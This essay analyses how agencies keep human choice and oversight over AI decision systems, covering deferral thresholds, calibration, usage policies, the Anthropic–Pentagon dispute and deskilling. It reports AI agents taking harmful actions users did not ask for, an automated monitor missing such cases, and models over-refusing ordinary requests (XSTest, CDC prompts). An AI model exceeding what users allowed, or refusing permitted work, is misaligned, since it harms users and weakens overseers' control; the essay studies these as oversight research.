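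In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Communications of the ACM quotes Riva, who thinks that professionals in healthcare or law may tolerate friction, but that people using consumer products or making routine decisions typically abandon systems that demand effort, even when the effort would help them. A caseworker can't abandon the agency's software, but to avoid the friction she can paste the claim into a public chatbot that answers immediately. She would then be making the decision with a tool that nobody at the agency chose.

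Others doubt that friction is the right remedy. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that making AI output easier to check can reduce overreliance without forcing anyone to check it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn against assuming that more demanding reflection protects people better. Tatiana Cutts argues that officials should follow a tool consistently once it has proved at least as good as they are. If she is right, there is little point in prompting them to second-guess it.

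These objections are strongest against a law that prescribes a particular step, such as a written reason for every claim. The agency would have to keep that step even if it made staff reject good advice, and the balance of benefit and harm could change with the next version of the software. A law could instead let the agency choose its own steps, but require it to test them on claims with known answers and show that staff make fewer errors with them than without them.

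## Designing systems that decline to decide

Friction slows down a caseworker who is about to use AI. An agency can also use a system that gives no answer on some claims, so that she has no AI answer to resist.

There are three ways to create a bias against use. The algorithm can pass a claim to staff whenever its chance of error is too high, a supplier can train a language model to hold back from certain actions, or the supplier's terms can forbid customers to automate certain decisions. The agency can usually set the algorithm's error limit, but the supplier controls the training and the terms.

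### When to pass a claim to a person

In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived a rule for when such a machine should decline to name a character. It should decline whenever a guess would do more harm, on average, than declining. Engineers call this option to decline the *reject option*.

Suppose a wrong decision at the benefits agency costs 100, in whatever unit the director likes, and a caseworker's time on a claim costs 2. Staff get 8% of claims wrong, so the average cost of a claim that a person decides is

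0.08 × 100 + 2 = 10.

If the system has a chance *e* of getting a claim wrong, letting it decide costs 100 × *e* on average, ignoring its small running costs. This is less than the 10 it costs to have staff decide only if *e* is below 10%, so the system should decide those claims and pass the rest to staff. The limit is two points above the staff's error rate because their time also costs money.

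So far the rule weighs human and machine errors equally. A director who wants a bias against AI can count each machine error as twice as bad as a human one, perhaps because the system tends to repeat its mistakes on the same people. The system's errors then count as 200 × *e*, and the limit falls to 5%.

Suppose the system's 500 monthly errors are spread unevenly. It gets 1% of the 7,000 easy claims wrong, 6% of the 2,000 medium-difficulty claims and 31% of the 1,000 hard ones. Staff get 8% of each kind wrong.

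| Who decides | Claims staff decide | Errors a month | Cost | Cost if machine errors count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 10,000 | 800 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The system decides everything | 0 | 500 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| The system passes on claims above 10% | 1,000 | 270 | 29,000 | 48,000 |
| The system passes on claims above 5% | 3,000 | 310 | 37,000 | 44,000 |

Passing the hard claims to staff cuts the office's total errors from 500 a month to 270. The stricter limit adds 40 errors a month and triples the work for staff, which is worthwhile only to someone who thinks machine errors are worse than human ones.

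I find it hard to defend a strong bias here.

Someone who would keep even the easy claims away from the system must consider a machine error more than ten times as bad as a human one. But with a weight, the director at least has to state a vague preference as a number that other people can dispute.

### Comparing the system with the person who would get the claim

The 8% is an average, and staff are better at some claims than others. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag train a system both to classify cases and to recognise which ones a particular expert should handle. The general approach is called *learning to defer*. For each claim, the system should decide only if

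its chance of error < the caseworker's chance of error + 0.02,

where 0.02 is the cost of her time divided by the cost of an error.

This can move claims from staff to the system or from the system to staff. Suppose the system has a 14% chance of error on claims about a rare illness, and staff have a 15% chance. A fixed limit of 10% on the system's chance of error sends these claims to staff at a cost of 17 each, when the system would have cost 14. On another claim, the system's chance of error is 5%, but the caseworker can cut hers to 1% by phoning a doctor who knows the claimant. Her decision would cost 3 and the system's would cost 5, so she should decide the claim, even though the system's chance of error is well below the fixed limit.

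The agency needs records of how often staff are wrong on each kind of claim, but the rule for sending claims to staff can make those records out of date. Once the system keeps the easy claims, staff see only hard ones. They might get better at these with practice, or they might get tired and do worse.

A system that passes its hard claims to staff will also look more accurate than it is. In the example with a 10% limit, it gets 190 of its 9,000 claims wrong, or 2.1%, while the agency as a whole gets 2.7% wrong. A supplier could lower its system's error rate further by having it pass on more claims, even if staff then made more mistakes on them than the system would have. The director should therefore judge the system by the whole agency's error rate.

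### Why the confidence figure has to be right

To apply the rule, the system has to estimate the chance that each claim is wrong. A system is *calibrated* if these estimates match how often it is wrong, so that about 4% of the claims it gives a 4% chance of error turn out to be wrong.

A stricter limit can't make up for inaccurate confidence figures. Suppose the system is overconfident and reports a 4% chance of error on each of the 1,000 hard claims, when the true figure is 31%. With a limit of 10%, it keeps every claim, and the agency is back to 500 errors a month. With the "cautious" limit of 5%, errors rise to 540, because the system keeps the hard claims and passes the middling ones to staff, who handle them worse than it does.

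Underconfidence causes even more errors in this example. If the system reports 12% for the 7,000 easy claims, it sends them to staff along with the hard ones, and errors rise to 760.

A system's error estimates have to separate hard claims from easy ones, as well as being calibrated. A system that gets 5% of claims wrong and reports a 5% chance of error for every claim is perfectly calibrated, but it would never pass a claim on if it were set to do so only when the chance of error exceeded 10%.

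The agency can correct some of this itself. If auditors check 200 claims that the system gave a 4% chance of being wrong and find 30 wrong, the agency can treat "4%" as 15% from then on. It should do this separately for groups such as people with rare illnesses, because figures that are right on average can be badly wrong for one group. The correction holds only while the software and the mix of claims stay the same.

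### How well language models signal their own errors

Language models often guess when they should decline to answer, partly because of how developers score them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, point out that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits uncertainty.

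They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. A model with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is over 90%. This applies Chow's rule to exam scoring, and a threshold of 90% corresponds to the agency's 10% limit.

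OpenAI's published results on SimpleQA, a set of short and deliberately difficult factual questions, show how much models can differ:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, looks slightly better on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors as GPT-5-thinking-mini. But even GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer, far above a 10% limit. Benefits claims are a different task, so these rates are weak evidence of how often either model would misjudge one.

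*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, is closer to the benefits office's situation because many of its questions leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. Across 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. A claim with a missing medical letter also lacks necessary information, and a model that reasons fluently may decide it without flagging the gap.

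Both sets of results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have had time to work on the problem since. An agency should test the model it plans to use on the agency's own claims. It could also run each claim several times and pass it to a person if the answers differ, though this won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### What developers train models to do

Chow's rule covers the chance of error but not whether a machine ought to make the decision. Developers try to address some of that second issue in training.

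*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Its highest priority is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. If Anthropic tells Claude to stop what it is doing, Claude should stop, and say so if it disagrees. Anthropic reasons that stopping rarely does harm, and that people need to be able to stop a model whose values have turned out wrong. Claude may also refuse to help with something it considers unethical, even if Anthropic asks.

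When Claude works alone on a long task, Anthropic wants it to be especially careful before destructive actions, since that is when asking a person is most likely to be worth the delay. The company expects to let AI do more on its own as trust grows, but for now it wants to avoid giving AI high-stakes power that people could not take back. An agency that automates one step at a time until it has no assessors left raises a similar worry.

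None of this amounts to a general preference for human decisions. Anthropic also writes that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful. Claude should generally follow a business customer's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, so it would probably give a benefits agency a recommendation on each claim if asked.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, separates two ways a model can do harm (OpenAI, 2025). It can pursue the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user only wanted tidied, or carry out the right task badly, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. OpenAI wants the model to ask questions when an action depends heavily on what the user meant, limit side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. *Our approach to the Model Spec*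 applies the same concern to tasks where the model has to fill in details that nobody specified. The Model Spec also includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI is used.

These are statements of what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

Even perfect training could not enforce a requirement that people choose to use AI. The model receives a claim and some instructions, which don't show whether the director studied the system for three months or a manager switched it on by accident. It could ask whether someone had approved its use, but the user could answer yes whether or not that was true. Training a model to be cautious suits dangers it can detect from the task itself, such as an instruction to delete a year of records.

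### Declining too much

A model that declines readily may also decline harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, fully refused 38% of them. Newer models may do much better, but these refusals show how a model can misread a request because of one word.

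Similarly, in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. People who study diseases will naturally ask about things that a general-purpose model has learned to treat as suspicious.

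Suppose a model at the benefits agency declines to decide any of the 400 claims a month that mention suicide, although it would have got only 2% of them wrong. Staff get 8% wrong, so leaving these claims to them raises the number of errors from 8 to 32 a month. These claimants also wait longer, and some of them are in serious distress.

XSTest and AbstentionBench measure whether a model answers questions, not whether it would decline to decide a person's claim. The agency could test that directly by giving the model 200 old files twice, once with an instruction to issue the decision and once with an instruction to summarise the evidence for a caseworker. If the model issues every decision in the first test and includes verdicts in its summaries in the second, the agency can't rely on the supplier's training to make the model hold back.

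### What suppliers forbid in their terms

OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The October 2025 version referred to high-stakes *decisions*, and its sensitive areas included employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, law enforcement and essential government services.

The one-word change could matter. "Actions" fits software that more customers now use, which sends letters and moves money by itself. But a customer could argue that a risk score is not an action, even if staff always follow it. It would be safer to name both.

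Anthropic and Google have similar rules with different gaps:

- Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review outputs in high-risk areas before they become final, and requires the customer to disclose that it used AI. The areas include claims for disability insurance, but the list doesn't name state benefits. The company also said that these requirements apply when consumers receive the outputs, and not when one business supplies another. Separately, it bans the use of Claude to determine parole or sentences, with or without review.
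- Google's policy of December 2024 forbids automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" if nobody supervises them. Its examples of high-risk areas include social welfare, so it plainly covers a refusal of disability benefit. "Supervision" could mean much less than reviewing each case, however.

Except for Anthropic's ban on parole and sentencing decisions, these terms require someone to review the system's output. They don't require anyone to have chosen to use it. An agency whose caseworkers approve 10,000 outputs a month without reading them might claim to comply with all three, although a supplier could reasonably reply that this isn't review.

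Suppliers also have trouble checking how customers use their systems. A company that sells access through its own servers can look for suspicious patterns, but it usually can't tell whether a caseworker read the file before she clicked. If the customer runs the model on its own closed network, the supplier may see nothing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over two such terms went to court. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's terms permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the undisputed facts set out by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits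 and could not see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

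The department argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. (US policy on autonomous weapons already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each target.) Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time if the department needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

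On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors could not do any business with it. The formal notices followed in early March and relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

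On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law she was considering covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would. The company had no access to the models once the department was running them. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found that it could not impose these much wider penalties.

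The company lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but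 thought the law depended on the company's actions rather than its motives.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before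 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). As of late November, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business, and the rest of the government is not barred from using it.

The appeals court's broad interpretation of "manipulation" is the part of its ruling that matters most to anyone designing systems that decline to decide. As Mondaq reads the ruling, ordinary model training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can all count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function it needs. If the ruling stands, a supplier that openly trains its model to leave some decisions to people could lose defence work for doing so.

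### Should a company set the limits?

Senior officials had deliberately chosen to keep every lawful use open, so the dispute was not about whether people should choose to use AI. Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses even when an official had chosen them. The terms are therefore more like a list of reserved decisions than a requirement that people choose to use AI.

The obvious objection to Anthropic setting limits is that nobody elected it. Unlike a legislature, which can debate a limit, hear from the people it affects and be voted out, a company can write one in private and change it whenever it likes, as OpenAI did when it replaced "decisions" with "actions". The appeals court's majority made a similar point when it held that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks.

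On the other hand, a company that declines to sell something isn't governing anyone, so long as the customer can go elsewhere. It may also know more than the customer about where its model fails. These arguments are strongest when the supplier states the limit before anyone signs. They don't justify requiring officials to phone the supplier during an operation, because the supplier would then be taking part in the decision. They are also weaker if there are only two or three suppliers and all set the same limit.

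Usually the customer can turn to other suppliers, which creates the opposite problem. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. If four companies could supply the benefits agency and three of them insist on human review, the agency can avoid it by buying from the fourth. Preventing this requires a law that covers every supplier, because one supplier's terms can only slow a determined customer.

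Switching does take time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. A delay like that gives legislators a chance to notice.

### When nobody is there to take the case

A system that declines to decide a case has to pass it to someone. The 10% limit was based on a cost of 2 for a caseworker's involvement, which covers only her time. If the claimant waits four months and falls behind on her rent, the delay might cost another 30. A case decided by a person would then cost 40, and the limit would rise to 40%. Until the agency hired more staff, it would be better to let the system decide even the hard claims, which it gets wrong 31% of the time.

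The military's worry is an extreme version of this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." People could die if a model unexpectedly refuses mid-operation, or if it identifies the wrong target and doesn't refuse.

The best protection in either setting is to know beforehand which cases the system will decline. A benefits agency that expects 1,000 hard claims a month can keep enough caseworkers to handle them. But an update can make the model start declining a new kind of claim without warning, so tests of each new version should count refusals as well as errors.

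### Advising without deciding

A system that declines to decide can still determine the outcome. Suppose it follows its rule and passes a hard claim to a caseworker with the note "probably ineligible, 69% confident". A caseworker with fifteen minutes for the file may simply refuse the claim. Claims refused this way still have the system's 31% error rate, even though the system passed them on because it handles such claims badly.

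The agency can reduce the system's influence on caseworkers by having it flag evidence or ask a question without giving a verdict. Some influence may remain, though, because caseworkers who know the system handles the easy claims may come to see every claim it passes to them as doubtful.

Mixing in some easy claims at random can hide that signal. If, to stay in practice, staff already decide a tenth of all claims without the system, those claims can go into the same queue as the ones the system declined, with no labels to tell them apart.

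## Checking that the choice is still being made

Two years after the director of the benefits agency approved the system, her signed order may still be in force even though nobody is really choosing to use the system any more. Caseworkers may be clicking "approve" out of habit. The agency may have let staff go because the system made the work faster, and those who remain may be out of practice at deciding claims without it. An auditor would have to look beyond the paperwork to find these problems.

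### When there are too few staff to say no

In the earlier example, a caseworker could decide 10 claims a day by hand or 30 with the system's help. Over a month of 20 working days, that is 200 or 600 claims, so the agency needs 50 caseworkers to decide its 10,000 monthly claims without the system and 17 with it.

Once the agency has cut its staff to 17, it can decide only 3,400 claims a month by hand. Switching the system off would add 6,600 claims to the backlog every month. The director still has the legal power to stop using the system, but in practice she can't use that power.

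The cuts can go further, particularly at a private insurer with cheaper rivals. If caseworkers start approving most recommendations after five minutes, a manager who sets staffing by the average time per claim will conclude that six people can do the work. Anyone who then wants to spend 15 minutes on a file has to take the time from other claims. Ben Green, quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), says human oversight of algorithms often fails because overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

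### Prompts that people stop reading

Research on ordinary software found years ago that people approve things without reading them. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), few users pay attention to permission screens when installing software, and people tend to accept consent notices that look like familiar boilerplate.

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, whose coding tool, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

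Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these prompts switched off.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so none of this proves that people were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a model that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

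The table shows the results. Anthropic published the totals and the figures for the two cases where only one side caught the command. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

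Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic then made automated approval the default. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used the check unless the user or an administrator had set something else. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would make the same change the next week. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

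Anthropic ran this research on its own product, and it benefits when customers let Claude work for longer without interruption. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own code might look harder. Anthropic doesn't state whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, even if real developers caught dangerous prompts three times as often as the testers did, they would catch only about 41% of them.

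The 89% may overstate how well the automated check works, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

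Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that someone who carefully reviews every action might do worse if they switched to the check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Stop asking, or ask about larger things?

These results can be read as showing that Anthropic was right to drop the human choice here. If testers had reviewed every command alongside the automated check, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, and they would have had to answer every prompt to do so.

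The other reading is that the tool asked people the wrong question too often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and so may not show that the user trusts the tool. A single command can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the file contains. (These are all cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approving everything does no harm.)

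On this reading, users rejected 39% of plans because a plan is something they can understand and care about. But they may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different feature. A fair test would be to hide one dangerous step in a plan and count how many people notice it.

Besides being asked less often, the larger question would have to be easier to judge. Testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they could have been very tired of prompts.

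The two readings are compatible, since a company could drop the prompt for each command and keep the one for each plan. At the benefits agency, a caseworker clicking on each recommendation is like a user approving a command, while the director deciding which kinds of claim the system may handle is like a user approving a plan. But caseworkers might not behave like the testers. They have the claimant's file in front of them, but they usually have to read it to tell that a refusal is wrong.

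### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that started using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

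The researchers compared those unassisted examinations with ones from the three months before doctors began using the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations but only 22.4% of the 648 unassisted ones that came after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

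The number of examinations also rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

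Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search the bowel. They also found that the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the published objections, that finding is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. If doctors had lost skill, the AI made up for only about half of the loss. But a change in the patients or the workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI. The Polish researchers, replying to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and to other critics, said that they had designed the study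 to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after giving it up. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that rise almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

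This is somewhat reassuring, but for the experienced doctors, the result is still compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI hadn't helped those doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues note another difference, that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work. Any loss may therefore fade after people stop using AI.

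*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study of 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre, also found no decline in unassisted detection. Three years of extra experience might have hidden some loss of skill. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study.

Experiments outside medicine show that people can do worse soon after they lose AI help. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people did reading comprehension problems, and some used AI until the researchers took it away. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, those who had used AI solved 76% and the others solved 89%. The AI group also skipped more problems, so some of the difference may come from lower effort rather than lost skill.

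A separate concern is that new caseworkers may never learn to decide a claim alone, which *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics where unrestricted AI improved students' practice but left them worse on their own afterwards. A tutor that gave more structured help largely avoided the harm. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better without it, although the study covered only six.

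So an agency can't assume that its caseworkers will lose their skill or that they will keep it, and it can't tell which has happened from how well they work with the system. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they did alone afterwards.

### Why approval rates mislead

The easiest figure for the agency to collect is how often caseworkers approve the system's recommendations. Suppose the system is wrong on 500 of the 10,000 claims a month, and caseworkers approve 97% of its recommendations and override the other 300. As before, overriding a correct recommendation always creates an error.

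| Which recommendations staff override | System's errors caught | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0 | 200 |
| A random 3% | 15 of 500 (3%) | 285 | 770 |
| Only right ones | 0 of 500 | 300 | 800 |

The approval rate is 97% in every row, but staff catch three-fifths of the errors in the first and none in the last. In general,

share of errors caught = override rate × share of overrides that are justified ÷ system's error rate.

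With these figures, that is 0.6 times the share of overrides that are justified. The agency can estimate that share by having auditors check some of the 300 overrides, which is much less work than checking all 10,000 claims.

An approval rate can sometimes prove that staff are rubber-stamping. If they approve 99.5% of recommendations when 5% are wrong, they are catching at most one error in ten. The rate can't prove that they are reading the files, though, because they could be overriding correct recommendations.

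### What an auditor can measure

The most direct test is to plant errors, as Anthropic did. Auditors take copies of old claims whose correct outcome they know, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the queue. They have to stop any resulting letters before anyone sends them. It seems fairer to tell staff that the agency does this, but not when.

A small test gives only a rough answer. If caseworkers catch 3 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Staff who really catch 38% of errors would have a roughly 2.5% chance of catching 3 or fewer out of 20, and staff who really catch 3% would have about the same chance of catching 3 or more.

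Catching 30 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 10% to 21%. Anthropic's test was large enough to narrow it to about 12% to 16%.

Even so, 3 in 20 may be all the director needs to know if she is relying on caseworkers to catch at least half of the system's errors. Caseworkers who typically caught half would do this badly in only about one test in 780, so she can conclude that they are falling short without knowing by how much.

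The planted errors should resemble the ones the system makes. If the system mostly overlooks letters but the auditors plant claims where the age is obviously wrong, staff will look better at catching its errors than they are. The auditors should also spread the errors over the day, since the testers in Anthropic's study did much worse after many prompts.

Auditors can also use real claims to measure how often staff agree with the system when it is wrong. They choose claims at random and work out the right answers before they see what the system or the caseworker decided. This avoids any doubt about whether the errors are realistic, but it takes far more work. At a 5% error rate, auditors would have to check about 400 claims to find 20 errors.

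Time per case is easier to collect. If a caseworker approves an 80-page file after 40 seconds, she hasn't read it. These times could also help show whether someone who must corroborate an output, as California's SB 947 will require, did more than sign. But a long time doesn't prove that a caseworker read the file, since she may have left it open while doing something else. If managers start rewarding longer times, more people will leave files open without reading them.

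The auditor should also ask whether the office could run for a week without the system. If its 17 caseworkers each decided ten claims a day, they would finish 850 of the 2,500 claims due that week. The director can calculate that without switching anything off, but a real trial might also show that newer staff don't know the procedure or that nobody has kept the old forms. The trial could begin with one team and leave out urgent claims.

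A trial would also show how accurate staff are without help. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. If auditors checked all 850 decisions, chance alone could move the measured error rate by almost two percentage points either way. They would probably notice a rise from 8% to 11%, but not a rise from 8% to 9%.

Finally, the auditor can compare the director's order with what the agency does now. The order might cover one version of the software, used to sort disability claims in an office with 50 caseworkers. If 17 people now use a later version to decide those claims, nobody has chosen the current arrangement.

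### Authorisations that expire

A rule can make each authorisation lapse after a set time, stopping the system unless the director renews it. The director then has to make the choice repeatedly, which limits how long a decline in the system's performance can go unnoticed. Suppose its error rate rises from 5% to 9% at some random point in the year, so that it makes 100 more errors a month than staff would. A yearly renewal would catch this after six months on average, by which time the system would have made 600 extra errors, compared with about 150 under quarterly renewal.

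The authorisation should also expire when something important changes, such as the software version or the law on eligibility. Otherwise the director might renew it in January and have no reason to review it when the supplier replaces the model in February.

Expiry fails as a check if the agency can't manage without the system. If a lapse would add 6,600 claims to the backlog each month, the director will sign the renewal whatever the test results show. The order should therefore set a minimum number of caseworkers, and the agency shouldn't go below it without a new decision. The rule could also allow one short extension, which someone outside the agency would have to grant publicly.

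Renewals can become a habit too. A director with forty systems to renew every quarter would sign 160 orders a year, and she might read them no more closely than her staff read recommendations. It makes sense to renew low-risk systems less often and to require a new test result with each renewal.

### Scheduled work without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, much like leaving the system out of one claim in ten. But the Polish study doesn't show that this is enough to preserve skills. Nearly half of the examinations in the later period took place without AI, and detection in those examinations was still lower than before. The doctors may not have lost skill, in which case there was less of a problem to solve, but if they did, a lot of unassisted work didn't prevent it.

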